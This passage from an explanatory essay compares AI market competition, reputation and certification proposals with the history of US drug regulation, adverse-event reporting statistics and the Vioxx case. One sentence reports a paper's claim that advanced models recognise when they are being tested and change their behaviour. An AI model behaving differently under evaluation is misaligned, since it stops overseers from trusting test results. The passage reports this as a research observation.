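Bueno de Mesquita thinks the model also explains why companies call for regulation while they spend billions to go faster. A rule that binds everyone lets each company be more careful without falling behind. Microsoft similarly asked in 2018 for rules on facial recognition that would apply to the whole industry. OpenAI's plea for a slower race fits this explanation, but it also fits Verdon's suspicion that large companies want rules that suit them.

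### No later sales to lose

A firm protects its reputation to secure later sales, but an irreversible catastrophe could end those sales for careful firms as well as the careless one that caused it. In the simple reputation formula, a 10% chance each year that a rival's disaster ends the market doubles the profit a firm needs for caution to be worthwhile. The people who run a developer also want to stay alive, but that motive does not depend on having customers.

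Courts and customers both respond to harm after it happens. Askell and colleagues add that a sudden leap in AI could give one developer so large a lead that it hardly needed customers. In their example, a company more than ten years ahead of everyone else in attacking and defending computer systems could gain much more by using that lead against competitors than by selling subscriptions. They call such leaps a hypothesis, but say the courts might also fail to keep up with fast but steady progress.

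Uncertainty normally gives an investor a reason to wait and learn more. Tan (2025) argues in *The Suicide Region* that a race to AGI removes this reason, because whoever waits may lose everything to a rival. He concludes that the race stops only if the racers themselves bear the losses from a disaster. Tan is writing about states, but this conclusion applies to companies too. He calculates how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again. But no court would survive the worst disasters to enforce that liability, so developers would have to pay beforehand.

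This argument applies only to the most extreme harms. After nearly all AI product failures so far, the developer has stayed in business and its customers have been free to leave.

### Volkswagen and Boeing

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, doubt that ordinary markets eliminate reckless firms. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point to two successful companies that cut corners. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers knew of flaws in the 737 MAX's flight control system and played them down, and crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Both companies paid enormous settlements, and both remain giants in very competitive industries. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same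 pressure to release better products sooner and more cheaply drove both scandals.

The survival of Volkswagen and Boeing is weak evidence that cutting corners was profitable. Both might be larger and richer today if they had been honest, and a list of surviving giants leaves out any careless firms that failed. But the two cases do show that a company can do very serious harm and keep most of its business, for reasons relevant to AI. Volkswagen's exhaust fumes harmed whoever breathed them, while its customers still got a car that drove well. Boeing sells to airlines, which can buy large jets from almost no one else but Airbus, whereas most AI users have more choice.

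Yudkowsky and Soares quote a headline from July 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI won a contract with the US Department of Defense while the most advanced version of its chatbot, Grok, was still identifying as Adolf Hitler. The Pentagon was better able than most customers to check what it was buying. Yudkowsky and Soares also complain that Anthropic has changed its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it could not meet them. If rivals see it that way, Anthropic's promises will do little to slow them down, because in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model a commitment works only if competitors believe it.

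### How the market's defenders can reply

Customers may do little to reward a developer for releasing early. Askell and colleagues concede that a first-mover advantage in AI may not exist, and they cite researchers who argue that latecomers in other industries often do better. A latecomer can copy the leader's research, see what customers want, and wait until the rules are clear. A programmer can switch chatbots in an afternoon, which suggests that the first mover's advantage is small, but a bank that has built its customer service around one model cannot switch as easily. Choi and colleagues also cite work suggesting that user data may give the leader less of an advantage where rivals can get similar data or where more data soon stops helping. In the racing example above, the firms no longer race if the first one keeps 55% of the market instead of 80%.

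Developers can also withdraw an unsafe product. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone within minutes, whereas Volkswagen had to get thousands of cars back to the garage to fix their brakes. Fast withdrawal limits the harm from a bad release, but it also gives developers less reason to wait. If the firms in the racing example could not withdraw their models and had to pay the liability again in the second period, each would expect to lose 10 from both releasing early, so both would wait. Withdrawal does not help when the harm is irreversible or when people have already downloaded the model and run it on their own machines.

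A better reply is that Choi and colleagues' model leaves out reputation. Apart from liability, a firm that causes a catastrophe in the model ends up no worse off than one that finds the same flaw in testing. A real developer has other products to sell and expects to release more. If an accident in the racing example also cost each firm more than 220 in other business, both would wait. Since 220 is only a little over two periods' profit from the whole market, reputation could stop this race without an enormous loss of trust, provided that customers did leave.

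The models reach different conclusions about competition largely because they rest on different assumptions about safety. In Tsoy's model of travel agencies, safety training doesn't detract from the product. In the AGI race models, safety work uses resources that could have gone into winning, and a catastrophe hits careful and careless firms alike. Tsoy's assumptions suit everyday errors that customers notice, while the race models suit dangers that fall on people who aren't customers, or on everyone.

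OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more like the case of the travel agencies. A developer has much more reason to hurry when a new model would put it just ahead of close rivals and the model's flaws would mostly hurt people who never bought it.

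## The case that institutions must supply the missing information

A law can slow a race and inform customers at the same time, and people who hold the third position often cite drug approval as an example. No company may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed its tests, so none can get ahead by skipping them. Patients who can't judge a drug themselves know that the FDA has reviewed it. Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist at the Future of Life Institute, argues in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* that approval turned a race to the bottom among drug companies into a race to the top. She thinks it could do the same for the most powerful AI models.

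### How drug approval began

Clark Stanley sold his "snake oil" to crowds at the Chicago World's Fair in 1893. In 1916 government chemists, enforcing a 1906 law on labelling, found that it was mostly mineral oil, and he was fined $20. In 1937 a badly prepared antibiotic called Elixir Sulfanilamide poisoned more than 100 Americans, many of them children. Basic tests would have revealed the danger, but the law still didn't require makers to test a medicine before selling it.

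Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. The drug could go on sale unless the FDA objected within 60 days, or 180 at most. Companies did not have to show that the drug worked. They could also give unapproved drugs to doctors to try on patients, with almost no supervision.

Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1957 as a sleeping pill and a treatment for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in at least 10,000 children. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who handled the American application, found the evidence of safety inadequate and resisted heavy pressure from the company. Javorsky writes that Kelsey rejected the drug, but the Cato Institute (2024) points out that the FDA was still reviewing it when the harm became known. Meanwhile, doctors had received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. The political scientist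 David Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that about 20,000 American patients took the drug and that ten babies were born with deformities.

The scandal helped to push a stricter law through Congress in 1962. The law required companies to show, with controlled studies, that a drug did what they claimed. It also gave the FDA control over human trials and removed the agency's deadline. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages to sell one drug in 1938, 430 pages for another in 1958, and about 72,000 pages for a new anaesthetic in 1968.

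Yet two drug researchers quoted by the Cato Institute believe that thalidomide could have reached American pharmacies even under the 1962 rules. The episode is a good argument for letting a sceptical official delay a drug's sale, but a weaker one for making companies prove that their drugs work.

### What doctors could not learn for themselves

The argument for requiring proof that drugs work came from Senate hearings that began in 1959, before the thalidomide scandal. Doctors chose the drugs and patients paid for them, so doctors had little reason to question a salesman's claims. The economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) quotes a former drug-company medical director, who testified that firms sold many of their failures. According to this testimony, by the time doctors learned what the company had known all along, it had two new products to replace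 the old one. Users of fast-changing AI models have a similar problem.

Seidman explains that experience taught doctors so little because, without a large controlled trial, they couldn't tell whether a drug was responsible for a patient's recovery. A drug can therefore be a credence good even for the expert who prescribes it. Seidman also notes that manufacturers generally made broader claims and disclosed fewer hazards in Latin America, where the rules were looser, than in the United States. Concern for their reputations evidently didn't make them candid where the law didn't require it.

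Drug approval also produced new evidence, because companies had to run studies. Los Angeles, by contrast, only had to publish hygiene scores that its inspectors already had. In AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski says people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI Now thinks the makers of AI, who struggle to explain it themselves, need a similar incentive.

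Dietary supplements show what a market for pills looks like without FDA review. American companies have been able to sell them this way since 1994, provided they don't claim to treat, cure or mitigate a disease. Javorsky writes that many companies break this rule, while others get around it with claims such as promising better memory to people who fear dementia. She also says that unsafe products often reach the market. Even so, 80% of Americans take supplements, and the market is worth $40 billion.

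Unlike the buyers in Akerlof's used-car market, people keep buying supplements, which suggests that a lack of reliable information can free sellers from market discipline without driving away many customers. Continued sales also count against the idea that people need official approval before they trust a product enough to buy it. However, the comparison is loose because many supplements are milder than prescription drugs, and sales figures don't show how many people supplements injure or how far buyers believe the claims on the bottle.

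### What the 1962 rules cost patients

Peltzman concluded that the 1962 law cost patients far more than it saved them. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Because the number had begun to fall before the law passed, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to data from before the law, based on prescription sales, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. The model predicted that companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year without the law.

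That decline would have benefited patients if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for a new drug should have dropped as doctors learned how well it worked. He compared sales one year and four years after launch. Drugs introduced in 1960–62 had about 8.3% of prescriptions in their categories at both dates, although their prices fell slightly relative to those of older drugs. He estimated that patients wasted only about $0.4 million on each year's new drugs during their first year on the market.

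Peltzman then estimated the consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they actually pay. Before the 1962 law, each year's new drugs gave patients a surplus of about $43 million in their first year, after subtracting waste. After the law, the surplus was about $10 million. Adding up the benefits over the drugs' useful lives, with less weight on later years, he put the loss at $330–400 million for each year's drugs. He likened it to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

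Peltzman checked this result against the choices of better-informed buyers. In hospitals, specialist committees often chose the drugs. The new drugs of 1960–62 at first made up 5.6% of hospital sales in the relevant categories, against 14.0% elsewhere. If the committees had been avoiding useless products, ordinary doctors should eventually have followed them. But after four years the hospital share had risen to 11.8%, close to the 13.6% elsewhere. Experts who chose drugs for public assistance programmes in California and Illinois were also no more likely to list drugs that had passed the stricter review. California's list included 43% of the older drugs and 29% of the newer ones.

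Peltzman also considered whether independent checks made doctors more willing to prescribe new drugs. They didn't appear to, since the average new drug had about the same share of prescriptions as before, at about the same relative price. This finding challenges the view that approval builds trust.

At Senate hearings in 1973, the FDA replied that the number of important new drugs had remained stable and that Americans lacked no valuable drug known to be safe and effective. Seidman observes that this was close to true by definition, since the FDA decided what counted as known. The agency had approved no new drugs for heart disease between 1968 and 1972, and in 1974 an FDA official retracted the agency's earlier denials that Americans were getting new drugs late. But caution had benefits too. At the hearings, Peltzman mentioned practolol, a heart drug, as available in Britain but not in America.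 It later proved to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew the tablets in 1975.

A more basic weakness is that Peltzman assumes doctors learn what a drug is worth within four years. If drugs are credence goods, doctors may go on prescribing a useless one for decades, and steady sales then can't be used to judge waste. At the hearings, Senator Gaylord Nelson described a similar problem with a drug that doctors prescribed often, although most experts thought they should hardly use it. The hospital figures don't resolve this problem, because many of the same doctors prescribed in both places.

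Peltzman's 1973 estimate leaves out safety, and the market he used as his baseline already had safety review. The estimate is good evidence that demanding more proof can be expensive, but it doesn't show that patients would do as well if drugs needed no approval at all. An AI regulator could easily become too cautious in the same way. One FDA commissioner complained that Congress had often held hearings to criticise the approval of a drug but never to investigate a failure to approve one.

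### When too few users can read the certificate

The FDA keeps rejected drugs off the market, so patients can benefit from drug approval without reading 72,000 pages of documents. A certificate that leaves the choice to customers helps only if they understand it. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) studies what happens when many customers don't understand the certificate.

In their model, two firms each choose between a fast, cheap AI model and a more reliable one that is slower and costs more to build and run. The reliable model's accuracy is worth *v* to each user, and its slowness costs the user ℓ. It costs the firm an extra *c* per user to run and *F* to build. A truthful certificate identifies the reliable model, but only a share λ of users can make sense of it, while everyone notices the delay. On average, then, users think the reliable model is better by

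λ*v* − ℓ,

when its true advantage to them is *v* − ℓ. The firm can raise λ by spending more on certification, but each further improvement costs more than the last.

The market falls into what Zhang and colleagues call a quality trap when

max(*F*<sub>H</sub>, *F*<sub>L</sub>) < *F* < *F*<sub>W</sub>.

Here *F*<sub>H</sub> is the most a firm would pay to be the only one with a reliable model, and *F*<sub>L</sub> is the most it would pay to match a rival that already had one. *F*<sub>W</sub> is the most society should pay to have one reliable model instead of none. Within this range both firms sell the unreliable model, even though the technology for a reliable one exists and would be worth building.

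Suppose there are a million users, accuracy is worth $12 to each, the delay costs each $2, and the reliable model costs $2 more per user to run. Suppose also that 40% of users can read the certificate, certification is free, and each firm's most loyal users would need a $10 discount to switch. The paper's formulas then imply that society would gain from a reliable model that cost up to $4.1 million to build, but neither firm would pay more than about $270,000, so a model that cost $1 million would not be built.

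Zhang and colleagues compare three remedies, which work in different ways:

| Policy | What it changes | What it would take in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer certification | More users can reward reliability | About 57% of users understand the certificate, and one firm builds the reliable model |
| Minimum standard | Firms may not sell the unreliable model | Worthwhile if the reliable model costs each firm less than $4 million to build |
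| Liability | The unreliable model costs more to sell | Just over $2 per user in expected damages, and one firm builds the reliable model |

A minimum standard raises total welfare when the value of accuracy (*v*), minus the costs of delay (ℓ) and running the model (*c*), exceeds 2*F*, because both firms must pay *F* to build the reliable model. But a general standard also covers low-stakes uses. Someone who uses a chatbot to brainstorm party themes may value accuracy at only $3, less than the $4 it costs in delay and running expenses. Zhang and colleagues therefore prefer standards for particular high-stakes uses, such as medicine. Liability works even if no user understands the certificate, but only when someone can trace the harm to the model. They also suggest combining standards with liability by reducing liability for firms that pass an audit.

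Customers in this model never learn from experience, so a firm cannot build a reputation as Shapiro's newcomers do. The model also counts only harm to users. A minimum standard or liability could make firms protect people who don't use the product as well, but a certificate would not.

### Certifying AI products in use

In July 2026, the Digital Trust Council published a proposal for such a certificate, *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, by Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues. They think AI is becoming a market for lemons, because a company that pays for safety teams and outside testing looks much like a rival that only advertises its responsibility. Voluntary disclosure can even hurt the honest company, since competitors and people who want to sue it can use a list of its model's weaknesses. Investors struggle to tell the difference too. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that the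 paper cites, 73% expected companies with stronger responsible-AI practices to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess risk as good.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing laws, standards and other tools for governing AI. By their own scoring, only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme, gives the market a strong signal. They propose independent certificates at several levels, based on how a product performs in use and not only on tests of the underlying model. The higher levels would require evidence that the product both avoids harm and benefits people.

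The paper's most useful precedent is SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how companies protect customer data, which became almost compulsory when large businesses began to demand it from their suppliers. The paper concedes that AI buyers may care more about price or convenience, so it proposes building certificates into purchasing rules, investors' checks and insurance prices. Business buyers could probably create this pressure on their own, as they did with SOC 2, but people who use a free chatbot at home have no purchasing department to demand certificates for them.

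The proposal is less convincing about what the certificates would measure. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that current tests provide little evidence of real-world effects and that advanced models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. But to show that certification is feasible, they point out that developers already produce much of the evidence it would need, including results from such tests. A basic certificate could therefore rest on evidence they consider inadequate. A Connecticut law signed in June 2026 creates a pilot programme for independent organisations to verify AI systems, which may provide some practical experience.

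### Reviewers without a government behind them

SOC 2 also supports the view that the missing information doesn't have to come from the state. Verdon expects private auditors to appear because customers will want them. Zhang and colleagues agree that credible public comparisons of models could help the whole market, whoever produces them.

The history of drugs is less encouraging. The American Medical Association had been evaluating drugs for doctors since 1905, more than thirty years before Elixir Sulfanilamide. Although Peltzman had doubts about the 1962 law, he described why private reviewers might do too little. People can share a review without paying for it, which makes it hard to sell. If the manufacturer pays instead, readers have reason to doubt the review. Free benchmarks funded by universities or charities avoid some of these problems, but their authors can't make a developer hand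 over its internal test results or delay a release.

Government reviewers face financial conflicts of interest too. According to Javorsky, drug companies' fees make up about 47% of the FDA's budget. In 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the evidence showed that the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm worked, and none of the 11 voting members said yes. The agency approved the drug the next year anyway. A congressional investigation found that the agency had worked too closely with the manufacturer.

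Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposes a compromise in which companies and civil society write safety standards under government supervision. American stockbrokers already work under a similar arrangement, in which an industry body writes rules and a federal agency oversees it. Companies would have to meet the minimum standards, and customers could reward those that exceeded them. If customers could see which companies had done so, this would resemble Shapiro's case, in which a legal minimum makes reputation more effective.

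### Whether AI is enough like a drug

Faisal Hoque, a business author, rejects the comparison between AI and drugs in Fast Company's *You can't recall AI like a defective drug* (March 2026). A new drug costs an average of $1.1 billion to bring to market, so regulators have fairly few companies to watch, whereas people can adapt a capable AI model on a home computer. Once people have copied a model, it can spread beyond anyone's control. AI models also change so quickly that each one would be obsolete before a drug-style review approved it.

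A model that runs only on the developer's own computers is much easier to recall. Information Matters describes one such recall in 2026, involving Anthropic's Fable 5. But rivals may already have imitated a model by training on its answers before it is recalled. Hoque cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies used 24,000 accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

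But a product that nobody can recall needs more checking before release. Javorsky starts from the same difficulty as Hoque but reaches the opposite conclusion. The FDA doesn't depend mainly on recalls. AI Now finds that the agency's power is greatest before a drug goes on sale and drops significantly afterwards.

The time a review takes is a better reason to doubt the drug model. A review that took years would deprive users of many useful products, as Peltzman thought the 1962 law did, and one that took only weeks could not reveal harms that develop slowly. Expensive reviews may also favour large companies. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon found that regulation was a major cause of rising costs and risks in drug research, and that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational firms.

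According to AI Now, deciding what to test is also difficult. The FDA asks whether a drug is safe and effective for a stated purpose, and a regulator could ask the same of a chatbot that advises patients about rashes. But the general model underneath may also write software, tutor children and screen job applicants, and nobody can list in advance all the harms it might cause. AI Now therefore thinks FDA-style review fits finished applications best, and that developers should at least document their general models well enough for others to test what they build on them.

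## How harm from drugs is found and what it costs the maker

A drug that has passed FDA review can still turn out to be dangerous, and the agency keeps collecting evidence about it for as long as it is on sale. Drug companies must by law report injuries, and pharmacies keep records of which patient took which drug, so harm from drugs is easier to trace than harm from almost any other product. Drugs are therefore a good test of how well customers can discipline a company once others help them find the harm.

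### Harms that trials miss

*The Effects of Pharmaceutical Marketing and Promotion on Adverse Drug Events* (David, Markowitz and Richards-Shubik, 2010) explains why doubts about a drug's safety remain after approval. Trials are short, enrol too few elderly people, and often exclude people who have other illnesses or take other drugs. Once the drug is on sale, doctors can also prescribe it for purposes that no trial examined.

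Trials are too small to reveal rare harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it in trials, the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. The company would need about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance, and one case wouldn't prove that the drug was the cause.

Researchers can also miss a common harm in a trial because of the harm's base rate, which is how often it occurs in people who do not use the product. Suppose 1% of patients have a heart attack each year without the drug, and the drug raises this to 1.3%. In a one-year trial with 1,500 patients on the drug and 1,500 on a placebo, the researchers should expect about 20 heart attacks in the first group and 15 in the second. Chance alone often produces a gap that large. But if a million people take the drug, it will cause 3,000 heart attacks a year, compared with 100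 cases of liver failure.

### Who has to report

After a drug is approved, the search for harm begins with reports of adverse events, which are harms that follow the use of a product, whether or not the product caused them. American doctors and patients may send these reports to the FDA, but they don't have to.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, a drug's maker must review everything it learns about possible harm, from any source in any country. It has 15 days to report an event that is both serious and unexpected. Serious events include death, disability, birth defects and hospital stays. An event is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it or describes something milder. The maker reports all other events every three months for the first three years after approval, and then once a year. If it fails to report, the FDA can take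 the drug off the market.

The forms ask for details that help establish the cause, such as whether the problem went away when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when they resumed it. A company can send a report without admitting that its drug caused harm. Without that protection, a company worried about lawsuits would have a good reason to avoid hearing about injuries. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend a similar mix of compulsory and voluntary reports for AI in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*.

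The FDA used to keep these reports in seven databases, which together received about 6 million a year. In March 2026 it launched a single replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which publishes reports as they arrive instead of every three months.

Reports of harm are easy to misread, even when they are published quickly. The Scientist's *The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard* points out that the site shows how many reports a drug has received but not how many people take it, so readers can't tell from the site alone how often harm occurs. Some reports are duplicates, and news coverage of a drug increases the number of reports. During the covid pandemic, anti-vaccine groups cited the number of deaths reported after vaccination as if the vaccines had caused them all. In a 2022 survey, only about one in four American adults understood that these reports were unverified and that the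 deaths might have had other causes. Customers who misread such figures can hurt the maker of a safe product by avoiding it.

In November the FDA set up a separate council to review vaccines, blood products and gene therapies already on sale, according to Akin's *FDA Creates CBER Safety Council* (2026). Its members work apart from the offices that approve these products, whose staff might be slow to see their own mistakes. Akin adds that in other areas the FDA has favoured bringing approval and later review closer together, because people who know a product's benefits are better able to judge a new risk.

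### How a computer picks out a suspicious drug

Nobody can investigate 6 million reports a year one by one, so regulators first use statistics to decide which to examine. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed a simple method using British reports. The proportional reporting ratio compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular event with the same share for all other drugs. If *A* of a drug's reports mention the event and *B* do not, and the figures for all other drugs are *C* and *D*, the ratio is

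PRR = (*A*/(*A* + *B*)) ÷ (*C*/(*C* + *D*)).

Suppose the database holds 1,000 reports about one drug and a million about other drugs. Thirty of the reports about this drug mention liver failure, and another 30 mention a heart attack.

| Event | Share of this drug's reports | Share of other drugs' reports | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver failure | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 3,000 of 1,000,000 (0.3%) | 10 |
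| Heart attack | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 25,000 of 1,000,000 (2.5%) | 1.2 |

Evans and colleagues counted a combination of drug and event as a signal if it had at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what one would expect if the drug and the event had nothing to do with each other. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006), which adopts almost the same thresholds, gives the formula

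χ² = *N*(*AD* − *BC*)²/((*A* + *B*)(*C* + *D*)(*A* + *C*)(*B* + *D*)),

where *N* is the total number of reports. It comes to about 241 for liver failure and 1 for heart attacks. Liver failure therefore passes every test easily, while heart attacks fail two of the three, although both events have the same number of reports. If the drug's other 970 reports stayed the same, seven reports of liver failure would be enough for a signal. It would take 52 reports of heart attacks.

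Common harms are easy to miss in this way because reports about other drugs already mention them so often. A second drug with thousands of heart attack reports can make the first drug's harm even harder to detect, because those reports raise the share for "all other drugs" and so lower the first drug's ratio. This effect is known as masking. The European Medicines Agency warns that the absence of a signal doesn't rule out harm.

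The agency also tests whether the ratio's 95% confidence interval lies entirely at or above 1. In the example, the interval for heart attacks runs from 0.84 to 1.71, so there is still no signal. With ten times as many reports in the same proportions, it would run from 1.07 to 1.34, and this test would flag the drug. Even then, a ratio of 1.2 is weak evidence, because it could easily arise if the drug's users are older than average or have read about heart attacks in the news.

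Evans and colleagues applied their method to 15 new drugs with many reports and found 481 signals from 1996 to 1998. About 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, and 13% probably came from the disease the drug was treating. The other 17%, or about 80 signals, needed investigation.

### From a signal to a warning

In the United States, a 2007 law requires the FDA to screen its reports regularly and publish a list of potential signals every quarter. The FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* states that a drug's appearance on the list doesn't mean it caused the reported harm. Officials read the individual cases, and researchers may use medical records or insurance claims to compare people who took the drug with similar people who didn't, which supplies the base rate that the reports lack. The FDA can then change the label, restrict the drug's use or,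 in rare cases, remove it from sale.

Reports of harm do seem to influence decisions to change a drug's label. David and colleagues studied 65 active ingredients used for arthritis pain, depression, high cholesterol and allergies in 2003 and 2004. For arthritis and depression drugs, 100 additional reports of very serious harm were associated with an increase of about one percentage point in the chance of a label change, which averaged only 4% in any month. The link was weaker and less certain for cholesterol and allergy drugs.

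But most harm never reaches the database. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) combined 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers looked intensively for drug reactions and checked how many had been reported. In the median study, 94% had not. For serious reactions, the median unreported share was 80% in general practice and 95% in hospitals.

Even life-threatening drug reactions can go unreported. One example is toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction usually caused by a drug, in which large areas of skin peel off. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a Canadian study found 674 episodes over six years, and doctors and others had reported only 4% of them to the national programme. One Australian centre, by contrast, had reports for about 72% of its 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

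If every kind of event were underreported equally, the proportional reporting ratio wouldn't change, because each event's share of the reports would stay the same. But there would be far fewer reports. At a reporting rate of 6%, a harm that had struck 30 patients would produce about two reports, which is below the minimum of three. In practice, reporting rates also differ between kinds of events. A doctor is probably more likely to wonder whether a new drug was the cause when a healthy young patient's liver fails than when a 70-year-old smoker has a heart attack.

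### Years on the market

In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson searched for every medicine that a company or regulator anywhere had withdrawn between 1950 and 2014 because of suspected harm. The median delay from the first published report of the harm to the first withdrawal was six years. Drugs launched after 1960 had typically been on sale for four years before the first report appeared. The median delay from that report to withdrawal was three years, but for a quarter of these drugs it was eight years or more.

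Newer drugs look better in these figures partly because the study could include a drug launched in 2005 only if it was withdrawn within about nine years. Any dangerous drug from that period that stayed on the market longer is missing. Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent fall since 1960 in the delay between first report and withdrawal.

Some delay is reasonable, since a single report proves very little and withdrawing a useful drug also hurts patients. In 71% of cases, the best evidence available before withdrawal was still only case reports (doctors' accounts of individual patients) or something similar. Countries also disagreed about which drugs to withdraw. Of the 462 drugs, only 43 were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country. Withdrawals were rarest in Africa, where many regulators have few resources.

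Meanwhile the maker continues to promote the drug. American companies spent about $27.7 billion on promotion in 2004, three times as much as in 1996, and most of it was aimed at doctors. David and colleagues suspected that promotion raises the rate of harm by persuading doctors to prescribe a drug to people it suits less well. They compared monthly spending on each drug with reports of very serious harm, adjusting for the number of prescriptions.

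For arthritis drugs, an increase of one standard deviation in spending on sales visits to doctors went with about 60% more reports per prescription. An increase of one standard deviation in advertising to the public went with about 20% more. Advertising also raised reports for depression drugs by about 5%. But cholesterol drugs had 22% fewer reports when companies spent more on sales visits, and allergy drugs showed no sign of harm from promotion.

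David and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how well doctors can act as gatekeepers. A blood test shows whether a patient has high cholesterol, but for pain a doctor depends largely on what the patient says, and a patient who has seen an advertisement may be insistent. Advertising might also remind people to report problems, which would raise the number of reports without any increase in harm, but that seems a less likely explanation for the effect of private visits to doctors.

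### Vioxx

The arthritis drugs in that study included Vioxx, the painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004. David and colleagues got similar results without it. The FDA had approved Vioxx in May 1999. It worked about as well as older painkillers such as naproxen, and Merck hoped to show that it caused fewer stomach ulcers and bleeds.

Merck's trial of 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis confirmed this advantage. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier and colleagues, 2000) reported about half as many serious stomach problems on Vioxx (rofecoxib) as on naproxen. But patients on Vioxx had 20 heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen, and the published article left out three of the 20.

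Merck argued that patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than those on naproxen because naproxen had protected the heart, not because Vioxx had damaged it. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show which explanation was right. Naproxen does make blood less likely to clot, but to explain the whole difference it would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. *Risk of Cardiovascular Events and Rofecoxib* (Jüni and colleagues, 2004) later combined all the randomised trials and found that, by the end of 2000, patients on Vioxx had been 2.3 times as likely to have a heart attack as those in the comparison groups. That estimate was based on only 52 heart attacks, and the true figure could have been anywhere from 1.2 to 4.3. Even so, Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years before it did.

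Merck continued to sell Vioxx. In 2000 the company spent about $160 million advertising it to the American public, more than PepsiCo spent advertising Pepsi. In September 2001 the FDA sent Merck a warning letter in which the agency accused it of playing down the heart attacks when promoting the drug to doctors. The label did not mention the trial's heart findings until April 2002. At that time the FDA had to negotiate the wording of a new warning with the manufacturer, and Congress did not give it the power to order one until 2007. Vioxx sales stayed at about $2.5 billion a year from 2001 to 2003.

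The answer came from a trial that Merck was running to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. This trial did have a placebo group. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier and colleagues, 2005) reports that 46 of the 1,287 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on placebo. Merck stopped the trial and withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, without an order from the FDA.

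By then about 20 million Americans had taken Vioxx. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in *Risk of Acute Myocardial Infarction and Sudden Cardiac Death* (2005) that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. To get this estimate, they applied the increased risk found in trials to the number of prescriptions. It is necessarily rough because it depends on how likely the patients were to develop heart disease without the drug.

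The harm from Bayer's cholesterol drug Baycol was discovered much sooner than the harm from Vioxx. Baycol could cause rhabdomyolysis, a rare breakdown of muscle that can destroy the kidneys. Because the condition is so unusual, doctors who saw a case suspected the drug. *Cerivastatin and Reports of Fatal Rhabdomyolysis* (Staffa, Chang and Green, 2002) gives a rate of about 3.2 reported deaths per million prescriptions of Baycol, against 0.2 or fewer for each of its competitors. Bayer withdrew Baycol in August 2001, about four years after approval, when the FDA knew of 31 American deaths. Vioxx probably hurt thousands of times as many people and was on sale for more than a year longer.

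### Doctors and insurers as buyers

Patients needed a doctor's prescription to get Vioxx, and insurers often paid for it. Doctors and insurers both know much more about drugs than an ordinary customer does. A doctor can read medical journals, compare many patients and switch to another drug fairly easily. An insurer that pays for both the pills and the treatment for any later heart attack has a financial reason to prefer the safer product.

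A doctor could have learned almost nothing about Vioxx's risk from her own patients, though. In the colon trial, the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events was 1.50 for every 100 patients treated for a year with Vioxx and 0.78 with placebo. A doctor with 50 patients on Vioxx would therefore have seen about one extra event every three years, and she could not have told it apart from the one that would have happened anyway.

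Doctors could have learned more from the 2000 trial, which appeared in a leading medical journal, and some published warnings. But busy doctors heard much of their information about Vioxx from Merck's sales staff, who had an explanation ready for the trial's results. The steady sales suggest that most prescribers accepted it or thought the risk worth taking. Even the expert hospital committees in Peltzman's study couldn't have learned the answer until someone ran the necessary trial.

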